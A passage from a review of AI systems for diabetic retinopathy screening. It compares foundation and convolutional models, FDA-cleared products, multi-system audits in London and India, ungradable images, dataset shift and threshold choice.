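*Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific Model* (2025) fits the pattern for small training sets. After training on Messidor-2, RETFound reached a kappa of 0.40 on APTOS, while three sizes of DINOv2, a foundation model trained on everyday images, scored 0.17 to 0.29. All four agreed poorly with the human grades. A larger training set doesn't guarantee the opposite result, but on BRSET, Jespersen found that large transformers, including RETFound, had no advantage over convolutional networks. All the models in that comparison were poorly calibrated, meaning that their predicted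 probabilities did not match how often disease was present.

In *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026), an ordinary vision transformer had an AUC of 0.920 on APTOS, the external test set, and an adapted DINOv2 had 0.907. How a model is adapted can matter as much as which model is used. *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (May 2026) reports that RETFound did substantially better on a small dataset when the researchers froze it and trained only a final layer than when they retrained the whole network.

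The strongest recent claim for a design built on a convolutional network comes from Bragança and colleagues, who added several modules, including a small transformer, to a ConvNeXtV2 network and trained it on Kaggle EyePACS and DDR. It reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.920 on EyePACS, and 0.865 on APTOS and 0.720 on Messidor-2, neither of which it had trained on. It also outperformed RETFound on every collection they tried. However, they kept RETFound frozen and graded each photograph by its nearest neighbours among the training examples, while their own network was fully trained on the task. The comparison therefore shows that their system works well, but not that convolutional networks beat foundation models.

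## Accuracy in clinical trials and working screening programmes

Researchers using a public collection of retinal photographs can leave out the bad ones. In a clinic, a nurse or technician takes the photographs, some patients are hard to photograph because they have cataracts or small pupils, and the company has to fix the operating threshold in advance. A clinical study therefore tests the whole process, from taking the photograph to producing a result, and includes cases where the system gives no result.

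### The trials behind US clearance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first DR classifier, IDx-DR, in April 2018. It detects more-than-mild DR in adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with DR, according to the device database Innolitics. It gives its result without a human grader.

Retinal Physician reports that Abràmoff and colleagues ran the 2018 primary care trial of IDx-DR on 900 patients. The classifier's sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% were lower than the benchmark results of Gulshan and colleagues, but it was measured against a harder reference standard. A reading centre graded wider, stereoscopic photographs and OCT scans of each patient. These can show disease outside the area covered by the classifier's own photographs, and macular thickening that is not visible in a flat photograph.

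A primary care trial of this size includes few people with advanced disease. If 20 patients had proliferative DR and the software detected all of them, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 86%, because a classifier with that sensitivity would detect all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

EyeArt followed in 2020, and Ipp and colleagues (2021) published its trial, with a sensitivity of 95.5%. This result can't be compared directly with IDx-DR's, because the trials enrolled different patients and each company chose its own threshold. Retinal Physician reports sensitivities of 92% to 93% and specificities of 89% to 94% for a third system, AEYE-DS, in two company trials. AEYE Health announced their publication in a peer-reviewed journal only in September 2026 (*AEYE-DS Clinical Trials Published*, 2026).

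Four companies have FDA-cleared systems as of late 2026. MedIndexer's *FDA clears iHealthScreen’s AI diabetic retinopathy screening software* (2026) covers the newest, iPredict-DR. It detects more-than-mild DR, according to PharmaShots' *iHealthScreen Reports FDA Clearance of iPredict-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, although some news reports described it as a test for mild disease.

| System | First cleared | Detects | Cameras |
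|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, now LumineticsCore (Digital Diagnostics) | April 2018 | More-than-mild DR | Topcon NW400 |
| EyeArt (Eyenuk) | 2020 | More-than-mild DR; vision-threatening DR | Two Canon CR-2 models |
| AEYE-DS (AEYE Health) | November 2022 | Referable DR | A tabletop camera; the handheld Optomed Aurora |
| iPredict-DR (iHealthScreen) | July 2026 | More-than-mild DR | iCare DRSplus |

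The EyeArt cameras are those the American Academy of Ophthalmology listed when the FDA first cleared EyeArt. Google's system, which clinics in India and Thailand have used, is not one of the four systems.

FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2022) lists AEYE-DS as "substantially equivalent", which means comparable to a device already on the market. Clearance does not rank the products, so a clinic choosing between them needs results from tests on the same patients.

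### Eight systems on the same London patients

In an early comparison in 2021, Lee and colleagues ran seven algorithms on 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans, and sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, according to Retinal Physician. Most of the algorithms did no better than human graders, and one caught only 74% of proliferative cases. They did not name the products, so clinics cannot use the results to choose one, and the software is now at least five years old.

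The largest comparison since then, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025), names the eight commercial systems it tested. It ran them on about 1.2 million images from the screening programme in north-east London. The images came from every screening visit in 2021 and 2022, and 201,438 visits by 126,365 people had complete grades. None of the companies had trained its software on these images or had access to the human grades.

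The team had invited 25 companies. Digital Diagnostics, Google and iHealthScreen were among those that did not take part. The reasons companies gave for withdrawing included doubt that their software would do well on the London photographs, according to the study's *Supplementary appendix* (2025). The software from the eight companies that stayed may therefore perform better than the market as a whole. Eyenuk took part with EyeArt 3.0.0, but the FDA cleared version 2.2.0 in June 2023, according to RegDataLab's *PIB — Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device Class II*. The London results may therefore not apply to the software in US clinics.

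The reference standard was the programme's final human grade for the patient's worse eye. On England's scale, mild disease (R1) is referable only if the macula is affected, while pre-proliferative (R2) and proliferative disease (R3) are always referable. The table gives the number of visits in each group and the percentage that each system flagged.

| System | No visible disease (131,669) | Mild only (39,668) | Mild with macular disease (18,620) | Pre-proliferative (3,881) | Proliferative (1,978) | All referable (24,479) |
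|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | 4.3 | 44.1 | 79.9 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 84.2 |
| Remidio | 8.6 | 54.3 | 83.5 | 98.9 | 97.1 | 87.0 |
| OphtAI | 13.2 | 66.3 | 87.3 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 89.8 |
| Retmarker | 18.2 | 46.1 | 79.5 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 83.7 |
| EyeArt | 26.4 | 84.5 | 97.8 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| DRISTi | 38.9 | 60.8 | 83.7 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 87.2 |
| Eyecheckup | 50.6 | 91.9 | 94.8 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 95.8 |
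| NEC | 61.4 | 96.6 | 98.3 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 98.7 |

Mild disease with macular involvement makes up 76% of the referable visits, so it largely determines the figures in the last column. MONA missed a fifth of these patients but caught nearly everyone with more advanced retinopathy.

England expects its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for referable disease. Remidio is the only one of the eight that meets both standards, with 87.0% and 80.9%. The specificity standard is harsh for this software, though, because it is proposed for triage, and people would still grade every visit it flags. A false positive would therefore take up a grader's time but not send a healthy person to hospital. The workload would still differ greatly between products, with MONA leaving 23% of visits for people to grade and NEC leaving 74%.

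Some of the false positives may be real disease. A more senior grader checks every visit in which the first grader found DR, but only 10% of those in which the first grader found none, so disease the first grader misses often goes unrecorded. Rudnicka and colleagues cite evidence that human graders miss 11% of mild cases and 2% to 4% of referable ones. These error rates are too low to explain why NEC flagged 61.4% of the visits with no visible disease.

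### Why healthy eyes divide the systems and severe disease does not

Part of the spread comes from differences in what the companies set their software to detect. Rudnicka and colleagues counted a visit as positive if the software reported any form of DR, could not assess the photographs or failed to process them. NEC flagged 96.6% of visits with mild disease only. Those are correct detections of DR, but they count as false positives when the software is being tested for detecting referable disease.

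A system that must catch a single microaneurysm needs a low threshold. Many healthy eyes also have a small dark spot, and at a low threshold some of these spots trigger a false positive. MONA rarely flags a healthy eye and misses more than half of the mild cases, which suggests a much higher threshold.

Eyes with severe disease usually score far above any of these thresholds because they contain many lesions. Suppose a network has a 30% chance of detecting any given lesion, independently of the others. It would flag an eye with one lesion 30% of the time, an eye with three lesions 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and an eye with twenty lesions 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.7²⁰). Real detections are not independent, since a blurred photograph hides all the lesions at once, but more lesions still make detection more likely. A proliferative case also counts as detected if the software reports any DR in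 either eye, even if it doesn't recognise the disease as severe.

Six of the eight systems had a second threshold, designed for more severe disease. Rudnicka and colleagues give the results at this threshold in their appendix, so its effect can be checked directly. Each cell below gives the percentage flagged at the first threshold and then at the second, for five of the six systems.

| System | No visible disease | Pre-proliferative | Proliferative | All referable |
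|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 61.4 → 36.9 | 99.8 → 97.3 | 99.5 → 98.4 | 98.7 → 94.8 |
| EyeArt | 26.4 → 17.3 | 99.8 → 98.6 | 99.4 → 98.8 | 98.2 → 95.1 |
| OphtAI | 13.2 → 11.1 | 98.5 → 97.1 | 95.8 → 94.4 | 89.8 → 80.9 |
| DRISTi | 38.9 → 17.1 | 98.0 → 56.9 | 98.7 → 86.8 | 87.2 → 36.1 |
| Eyecheckup | 50.6 → 8.2 | 99.6 → 48.5 | 97.5 → 64.8 | 95.8 → 23.9 |

For NEC, the higher threshold removes two-fifths of the false positives in healthy eyes and still detects almost as much severe disease, so its 61.4% partly reflects the choice of threshold. Thresholds do not explain the whole difference between the systems, because EyeArt also separates healthy eyes from those with referable disease better than NEC does. At the second setting, it flags less than half as many healthy eyes as NEC and still finds slightly more referable disease.

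DRISTi and Eyecheckup miss much of the severe disease when their thresholds are switched. They also stop distinguishing mild disease from none. Eyecheckup flags 8.4% of visits with only mild disease and 8.2% of those with no visible disease. Many of these remaining positives probably come from photographs that the software could not read. Among people with no visible disease, Eyecheckup flags 2.4% of those aged 30 to 44 and 20.4% of those aged 75 or over, an age group in which cataracts are common.

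The small differences in the proliferative column still matter to patients. NEC missed proliferative disease at about 10 of 1,978 visits (0.5%), and OphtAI missed it at about 83 (4.2%).

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the eight systems detected pre-proliferative and proliferative disease as well as or better than first graders, but this depends on what counts as detection by a grader. First graders called 95.8% of the proliferative visits referable, and all eight systems did at least as well. But the software only had to report some DR, and by that standard first graders detected 98.4%. Three systems (NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi) beat that figure. However, the comparison favours the graders, because a first grader's "no disease" often became the final grade without a check.

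### Differences by ethnicity and age

About 39% of the London visits were by South Asian patients, 32% by White patients and 17% by Black patients. Rudnicka and colleagues chose a sample large enough to measure sensitivity for proliferative disease precisely in each group. A system's sensitivity for pre-proliferative and proliferative disease typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups.

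The differences are larger for milder disease and for false positives, and they vary in direction. EyeArt flagged 48.1% of Black patients without referable disease and 35.8% of White patients without it. For DRISTi, the figures were 37.8% of Black patients and 54.4% of White patients. DRISTi also detected 83.9% of referable disease in Black patients and 91.0% in White patients. Both DRISTi gaps would appear if White patients' photographs tended to get higher scores, with or without disease, and so crossed a shared threshold more often.

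A shift in scores cannot account for OphtAI's results, because the system found less of the referable disease in Black patients (87.4%) than in White patients (92.4%) and also had a slightly higher false positive rate in Black patients. The mix of disease explains part of such gaps. Mild disease with macular involvement, the hardest referable group to detect, makes up 79% of referable visits among Black patients and 70% among White patients. The mix does not explain DRISTi's gap, because within this grade DRISTi still found 80.4% of cases in Black patients and 87.7% in White patients, according to the appendix.

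Age makes a larger difference than ethnicity. Among people without referable disease, DRISTi flagged 25.4% of those aged 30 to 44 and 66.4% of those aged 75 or over. MONA's sensitivity for referable disease fell from 90.2% in people under 30 to 76.2% in the oldest group. Human first graders also did worse with older patients, referring every patient under 30 with active proliferative disease but only 88.5% of those aged 75 or over. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest cataracts and small pupils as the likely cause.

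NEC doesn't fit this explanation. Among people without referable disease, its false positive rate was highest in the under-30s, at 83.5%, compared with 65.8% at ages 45 to 59. Something in young retinas seems to trigger the software, but nobody can identify it from counts of right and wrong results. A trial or audit of this type can't show which image features led to the correct results either, however many patients it includes. For example, England's proliferative grade includes stable, treated disease, and laser treatment leaves scars. A network that had learned to recognise the scars could score as well on those patients as one that recognised new vessels.

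### Google's system after deployment in India

Scotland has used automated triage since 2011, and Singapore has deployed the SELENA+ system nationally. But few programmes publish how accurate their software is once it is in use. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, did so for Google's ARDA system, which had screened 600,000 patients. They randomly sampled about 1% of the patients screened at 45 sites in southern India between January 2019 and July 2023. US ophthalmologists graded one photograph from each of 4,537 patients and settled their disagreements.

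Of these photographs, 3,941 were gradable, and 146 of them (3.7%) showed severe non-proliferative or proliferative DR. ARDA's sensitivity for this group was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%, but only 50.7% of the patients it placed in this group belonged there.

The cause is again low prevalence. ARDA correctly flagged about 142 of the 146 patients with severe or proliferative DR (97.0%) and wrongly flagged about 137 of the other 3,795 (3.6%). Of these 279 positives, 51% had severe or proliferative DR, which differs slightly from the published figure because of rounding.

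Using odds gives the same answer in one step. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.970 / 0.036 = 27. The odds are 146 to 3,795, or about 1 to 26, before the test and roughly even after a positive result.

Many of the 137 false positives probably had some retinopathy. The sample contained 537 patients with mild or moderate DR, whose retinal images look more like those of severe cases than healthy people's do. Brant and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 67.9% for a broader target, sight-threatening DR, which adds macular oedema and covers 10.1% of the patients.

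ARDA graded the few severe cases it missed as moderate, which also leads to a referral. This is strong evidence that the system rarely overlooks advanced disease in a readable photograph, though the sample of 146 cases leaves some uncertainty (the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 92.6% to 99.2%).

### Weaker results in Indian public clinics

Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, tested other companies' systems in northern India and got much worse results. They used a low-cost camera without dilating drops, and patients sat in a dark room for at least two minutes to widen their pupils. The team invited five companies. One declined, and another, whose product had FDA approval, dropped out after an interim analysis found low specificity. The paper calls the remaining three systems AI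 1, AI 2 and AI 3.

In the first phase, 250 people with diabetes had both eyes photographed. A retina-trained ophthalmologist found DR in 133 eyes, about 27% of those that could be graded. AI 1 classified 446 of the 500 eyes as having DR, too many for it to be useful in deciding whom to refer. Across the three systems, sensitivity for any DR ranged from 60% to 80% and specificity from 14% to 96%. The team chose AI 3, which had the best overall accuracy, with 96% specificity and 68% sensitivity. It missed about 42 of the 133 eyes with DR.

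The company then spent four months changing the software before a health centre in Punjab used it on 343 patients. The paper's table must have swapped the sensitivity and specificity for any DR, which it gives as 99.6% and 64.7% respectively. The graders found DR in 189 eyes and the software in only 124, so its sensitivity could not exceed 66% even if all 124 were correct. With the figures swapped back, AI 3 missed about a third of the eyes with DR, much as it had before the changes. It found 78.9% of referable disease, but only 26.5% of macular oedema.

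The results differ from ARDA's partly because the tasks differ. Any DR includes eyes with a single microaneurysm, which is much harder to see than severe disease. The Punjab figure for referable disease is still well below ARDA's 95.9% for sight-threatening disease, although the definitions differ. Cameras, pupil size and training data also differed, so neither study shows which of these caused the gap.

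Accurate detection also helps only if patients act on their referrals. The Punjab clinic referred 64 people, and Duggal and colleagues could confirm that 9 of them saw an ophthalmologist. The harvest was the most common reason for not going.

### Photographs that cannot be graded

A sensitivity figure depends on how the researchers handled unreadable photographs. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have referable disease. The software cannot grade the photographs of 200 people, 30 of whom have the disease. Among the other 800, it flags 63 of the 70 people with the disease and passes 657 of the 730 without it.

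| What happens to the 200 ungradable patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers leave them out | 90% | 90% |
| The clinic refers them all | 93% | 73% |
| The clinic sends them home | 63% | 92% |

All three rows cover the same software. The first shows how the network performs on readable photographs, and the other two show what happens to patients.

Brant and colleagues left out the 596 photographs (13%) that their ophthalmologists could not grade, so their figures belong in the first row. Rudnicka and colleagues counted a visit as positive if the software could not assess the photographs, but left out the 5,622 visits that human graders had called ungradable. They also report results with those visits counted as needing referral, as English practice requires. This lowers EyeArt's sensitivity from 98.2% to 97.8% and MONA's from 84.2% to 75.2%, which means MONA passed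 nearly two-thirds of these visits as free of disease.

The same problem was more obvious at the Punjab clinic. Human graders could not read 50 of the 686 eyes, and 21 of those 50 had cataracts. Duggal and colleagues found that AI 3 rejected only 4 eyes and gave a result for nearly all the rest. A high share of gradable photographs can therefore mean that the camera works well, or that the software accepts photographs it should reject. AEYE Health's figure of over 99% of patients with a result needs to be read alongside the software's accuracy in patients with poor photographs.

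Strict rejection of poor photographs can also burden patients. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use Google's system in eleven Thai clinics. The system rejected about a fifth of the photographs in its first six months there. A rejected photograph led to a referral, so a patient with healthy eyes might have to travel to a specialist because the room was too bright for a sharp picture.

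Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) tested deep learning in a prospective study at several Thai screening sites, where it matched retina specialists. According to Retinal Physician, it also rejected between 8% and 39% of images, and poor lighting and weak internet connections disrupted the work. Clinics with such different rejection rates provide different services, even if accuracy on the accepted images is identical.

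England can reduce the harm from missed disease by using visual acuity as well as the photograph. When Rudnicka and colleagues also sent on everyone whose vision was 6/12 or worse, MONA's sensitivity rose from 84.2% to 88.1%, or from 75.2% to 86.5% with ungradable visits included. Its false positive rate also rose, from 13.5% to 26.0%.

### Prospective studies taken together

*Real-World Prospective Validation and Economic Evaluation of Deep Learning-based Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (Ran, Ding and colleagues, 2025) pooled 47 studies that tested classifiers on patients as they came in. The combined AUC was 0.974 for vision-threatening DR, 0.965 for any DR and 0.959 for referable DR. These are high values for real clinics, but the ranking of the three means little because different studies contributed to each figure.

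For referable diabetic retinopathy, the classifiers' performance varied with the region, the clinical pathway, whether staff dilated the pupils, and whether they checked image quality. It also varied with study size, grading rules, the reference standard and the network's architecture. These comparisons cannot separate the effects of factors that occur together. For example, a hospital that dilates pupils may also have better cameras and more experienced photographers.

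A health service that knows a classifier's average AUC must also choose the score above which to flag patients, a choice on which the London systems differed. If the scores of diseased and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.959 allows a sensitivity of 95% with a specificity of 79%, or a sensitivity of 85% with a specificity of 92%. In a programme where 10% of 100,000 patients have referable disease, the threshold with 95% sensitivity would find 1,000 more of them than the other threshold, but would also wrongly flag about 12,000 more people.

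## Experiments that change the camera, the clinic or the population

A clinic that buys DR software usually has different cameras, patients and graders from the sources of the training data, and researchers can seldom tell from a clinical study which difference affected accuracy. To find the cause, they run shift experiments, in which they train a network on photographs from some sources and test it on photographs from another, ideally one that differs in a single known way.

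### Four kinds of dataset shift

A network learns from pairs of a photograph x and a grade y. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *CauDR*, define a shift as any difference between the joint distribution of these pairs, P(x, y), in training and in testing. One can split this distribution in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) describes which photographs occur, and P(y) describes how common each grade is. P(y | x) describes which grades a particular photograph receives, and P(x | y) describes what photographs with a particular grade look like. The disease shares below and the example of DRTiD, a Chinese collection, come from *DRStageNet* (Men, Fhima and colleagues, 2023).

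| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Image appearance | The images, P(x) | A new camera gives stronger colours, the picture is blurred, or an undilated pupil lets in too little light |
| Disease frequency | The labels, P(y) | 19% of photographs are referable in Kaggle EyePACS, but 62% in IDRiD, from an Indian eye clinic |
| Patient population | The images, and often the labels too | Young retinas have a bright sheen |
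| Grading rules | The labels given the images | DRTiD's graders saw two photographs of each eye, but the network receives one |

A change in disease frequency alone doesn't affect sensitivity or specificity, but a change in grading rules is harder to deal with. For example, if an eye in DRTiD has microaneurysms near the macula and haemorrhages on the far side of the optic disc, the graders call it moderate. A network that receives only the macular photograph calls it mild, and the test counts this as an error even though the network read the photograph correctly.

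### Scores on unfamiliar collections

Wei and colleagues built the 4DR benchmark from four public collections of photographs, each taken with one camera model. They trained on three collections and tested on the fourth. The table gives five-grade accuracy for ResNet50 and CauDR, their own method. The "always healthy" column, calculated from the published grade counts, gives the accuracy of labelling every photograph disease-free.

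| Test collection | Camera | Photographs | Always healthy | ResNet50 | CauDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDRiD (India) | Kowa VX-10 | 494 | 34.0% | 52.9% | 60.5% |
| DeepDRiD (China) | Topcon TRC-NW300 | 2,000 | 45.9% | 48.6% | 54.2% |
| SUSTech-SYSU (China) | Topcon TRC-50DX | 1,151 | 54.8% | 65.2% | 72.7% |
| DR2021 (Paraguay) | Zeiss Visucam 500 | 1,437 | 49.5% | 55.1% | 59.9% |

On DeepDRiD, ResNet50 scores less than three points higher than a program that doesn't use the photograph. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the cameras, but the proportions of disease grades also differ: 18% of the Paraguayan photographs show proliferative disease, compared with 6% in DeepDRiD. They also don't report scores on photographs held out from the training collections, so the benchmark can be used to rank methods but not to measure how much the shift reduced accuracy.

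Mínguez Monedero, Westhaeusser and colleagues (2024), in *RADR*, came closer to changing only the camera. They removed the poor-quality photographs from Kaggle EyePACS and divided the rest into five groups by camera, A to E. A ResNet-50 trained on camera A alone reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.763 on new photographs from that camera. On the other four it scored 0.804 (B), 0.646 (C), 0.492 (D) and 0.724 (E). The network did better on camera B than on the camera it had trained on, so B's photographs must be easier to grade or contain a mix of grades that raises kappa. The drop on camera D is large, although the clinics that used it may also have had different patients.

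Networks trained on many sources can do far better. Men and colleagues used seven collections with 93,534 photographs in total. They left out six of the collections in turn, each time fine-tuning DINOv2, the transformer pretrained on everyday images, on the rest and testing it on the one left out. The seventh, Kaggle EyePACS, was always part of the training data, and for it they tested on photographs they had held back.

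| Test collection | In training? | AUC, referable DR | Five-grade accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle EyePACS | Yes (other photographs) | 0.955 | 84.2% |
| DDR | No | 0.970 | 77.9% |
| APTOS | No | 0.974 | 73.9% |
| BRSET | No | 0.970 | 80.8% |
| Messidor-2 | No | 0.979 | 79.6% |
| IDRiD | No | 0.984 | 71.7% |
| DRTiD | No | 0.922 | 61.8% |

The network has a higher AUC on five of the six unfamiliar collections than on the familiar one, EyePACS. Errors in the single grades of EyePACS lower its score, so the difference doesn't mean that shift helps. On Messidor-2, the network's AUC is 0.979, while Voets and colleagues reported 0.853 for the same photographs with different grades. DRTiD, where each grade is based on two photographs, was difficult for every network that Men and colleagues tried.

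Without seeing the labels, two retina specialists then reviewed the 247 photographs on which the network and the label differed by three grades or more. They judged 59% mislabelled and 10% ungradable, and 43% showed another eye condition. Some of the network's apparent failures under dataset shift are therefore errors in the reference standard. The review covered only large disagreements, so it doesn't measure how many labels are wrong overall.

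Mwavu, Kaggwa and colleagues (2026) report a much worse result in *Evaluating the Generalisability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*. They trained several convolutional networks on Brazil's BRSET and tested them on MoDRIA, a Ugandan dataset. The best AUC on BRSET was 0.989, but the AUCs on MoDRIA ranged from 0.514 to 0.610, not much better than guessing. One network still classified 88.2% of the MoDRIA photographs correctly, but a program that called every photograph negative could do the same if referable disease were rare enough.

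Mwavu and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in AUC to differences in population and imaging. Their experiment changed both at once, and the grading may have differed too. An AUC this close to 0.5 would be surprising if only the patients had changed, because a haemorrhage or an exudate looks broadly similar in any population.

A network can score highly on difficult photographs if it has trained on similar ones. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a network trained on photographs of undilated eyes, which field workers took with a handheld camera at 20 sites in India. The network reached an AUC of 0.99 for referable disease in cross-validation, which tests on held-back photographs from the same project.

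### Why the ranking can survive while the decisions fail

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but a patient is referred when their score passes the threshold. Suppose a clinic buys a camera that produces darker photographs, and every patient's score falls by 0.25 while the threshold stays at 0.40.

| | Five patients with referable disease | Five patients without | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
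|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old camera | 0.42, 0.55, 0.63, 0.71, 0.88 | 0.26, 0.30, 0.33, 0.38, 0.47 | 0.96 | 100% | 80% |
| New camera | 0.17, 0.30, 0.38, 0.46, 0.63 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.08, 0.13, 0.22 | 0.96 | 40% | 100% |

There are 25 ways to pair a diseased patient with a healthy one, and the diseased patient scores higher in 24 of them with either camera. Adding the same amount δ to both scores cannot change which is larger:

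P(s_diseased + δ > s_healthy + δ) = P(s_diseased > s_healthy)

However, a patient now needs an old score above t − δ = 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 to pass the old threshold t. Only two of the five diseased patients scored that high. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would restore the original sensitivity and specificity exactly.

A real network can behave similarly. Its score comes from a weighted sum of unit averages, c + Σ v_k · g_k. If the darker camera changes each average g_k by a fixed amount d_k in every photograph, the sum changes by Σ v_k · d_k for every patient. Converting the sum to a score between 0 and 1 makes the changes in score unequal but keeps the patients in the same order.

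A 2026 comparison measured how much the choice of threshold matters. It tested three networks for referable DR on six outside datasets, two from clinics and four from population studies or screening. Each network first used a threshold transferred from its development data, then one chosen for the new dataset.

| Network | Test group | AUC | Transferred threshold: sensitivity / specificity | Group's own threshold: sensitivity / specificity |
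|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small (convolutional) | Clinics | 0.971 | 98.5% / 69.9% | 90.8% / 91.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Small (convolutional) | Population | 0.960 | 96.8% / 86.9% | 94.8% / 91.0% |
| ViT-Small (transformer) | Clinics | 0.971 | 98.3% / 73.1% | 92.3% / 90.0% |
| ViT-Small (transformer) | Population | 0.965 | 97.2% / 78.3% | 90.0% / 92.8% |
| RETFound, DINOv2 version | Clinics | 0.974 | 98.2% / 72.0% | 89.9% / 93.5% |
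| RETFound, DINOv2 version | Population | 0.964 | 97.2% / 78.8% | 93.2% / 91.7% |

ConvNeXt-Small has almost the same AUC in both groups, but at one fixed threshold its specificity is 17 points lower in the clinics. This may be because clinic patients without referable disease more often have mild DR, which raises their scores.

The transferred thresholds here were too low for the new groups, unlike in the dark camera example, where the threshold was too high. They therefore missed few patients but raised many false alarms. A group's own threshold is not necessarily safer, because it was chosen by the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which gives the two rates equal weight. The predictive values imply that about 6.4% of the population group had referable disease. Among 10,000 such people, switching ViT-Small to the group's own threshold would avoid about 1,360 false positives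 but miss about 46 more people with the disease, so a screening programme might well decide against the switch.

### Young retinas that shine

Most developers test their classifiers on patients whose average age is 50 or older. Younger retinas often have a prominent sheen, and its bright patches can resemble exudates or cotton-wool spots. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Diabetic Retinopathy*, Tan-Torres, Praveen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this sheen misleads a classifier. They photographed the retinas of 321 patients aged 18 to 45 at an Indian clinic for young people with diabetes. Nearly all of these patients had type 1.

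| Target | Measure | Age 18–25 | Age 26–45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse DR | Sensitivity | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| Moderate or worse DR | Specificity | 97.9% | 92.1% |
| Macular oedema | Sensitivity | 79.0% | 77.5% |
| Macular oedema | Specificity | 97.0% | 92.0% |

Specificity was higher in the younger group for both DR and macular oedema, which suggests that sheen did not regularly trigger false alarms. This can't be assumed to hold for other classifiers, since NEC's product in London had its highest false positive rate in people under 30.

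The sheen seems to have misled the human graders instead. A review of the images suggested that they had mistaken it for the exudates used as a sign of macular oedema. When a grader marks a healthy macula as swollen and the classifier disagrees, the result is counted as a missed case. Tan-Torres and colleagues think this lowered the measured sensitivity for oedema, and propose OCT scans as a better reference. Sheen appeared in 94% of the images, leaving few without it for comparison. The 79.0% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.9% to 93.6%.

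### Training for cameras the network has not met

The simplest remedy is augmentation, which randomly alters photographs to give the network more varied training data. Mínguez Monedero and colleagues tried colour jitter, which changes brightness, contrast and saturation, and AugMix, which makes several copies of a photograph, alters each differently and blends them. The researchers also tried domain-adversarial training, which adds a second output that predicts the camera. The shared layers learn to make the grade easier to predict and the camera harder to predict, so that fewer camera-specific features remain. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa.

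| Training | Camera D (unseen) | Camera E (unseen) | Average of all five cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera A only | 0.492 | 0.724 | 0.686 |
| Cameras A, B and C | 0.589 | 0.741 | 0.742 |
| A, B and C with colour jitter | 0.522 | 0.678 | 0.684 |
| A, B and C with AugMix | 0.686 | 0.722 | 0.760 |
| A, B and C, domain-adversarial | 0.670 | 0.726 | 0.762 |

Colour jitter made performance worse, perhaps because colour helps to distinguish exudates from haemorrhages. AugMix helped when the model was trained on photographs from three cameras, but lowered the average from 0.686 to 0.600 when it was trained on photographs from one. Adversarial training helped on camera D and slightly hurt on camera E. This method needs a camera label for every training photograph, and giving the camera output more weight tended to make the grading worse. If one camera is used mostly on sick patients, removing traces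 of the camera could also remove traces of the disease.

CauDR works on the spatial frequencies of a photograph, which range from coarse shading to fine detail. A small module learns which frequencies matter for the grade, and the training program swaps the others between photographs, so a camera's characteristic look is no longer associated with any particular grade. This produced the average gain of 6.4 points over ResNet50 on 4DR.

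In *AdvBlur*, Kanagalingam, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025) blurred copies of the training photographs so heavily that vessels and lesions vanished and only the background colour remained. They trained the network to give each of the five grades a probability of 0.2 on these copies, which teaches it not to infer the grade from background colour. After training on cameras A, B and C, the network was 81.8% accurate on camera D and 83.3% on camera E, compared with 79.1% and 83.6% for RADR's adversarial network.

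The same method, trained on EyePACS, averaged 68.7% on Messidor, Messidor-2 and APTOS, three points more than RADR. When Kanagalingam and colleagues replaced their special loss for the blurred copies with an ordinary one, accuracy fell from 68.3% to 54.2% on APTOS but rose from 62.9% to 74.5% on Messidor. Removing the worst photographs from training and testing barely changed the averages.

Evidence is fairly consistent that training on more sources helps classifiers grade photographs from unfamiliar cameras and collections. In the RADR experiment, going from one training camera to three raised kappa on both unseen cameras. Men and colleagues found that training on several sources improved five-grade results on every unfamiliar collection except DRTiD, though single-source training did about as well for referable disease. More sources usually also mean more photographs, so these experiments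 don't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

### What a common test leaves of the gains

Developers usually report that their own method outperforms others, but the gains can shrink when another team runs it. The developers of DRGen, an earlier method, reported an average accuracy of 69.1% on Messidor, Messidor-2 and APTOS. According to Mínguez Monedero and colleagues, another team that retrained it got 58.5%.

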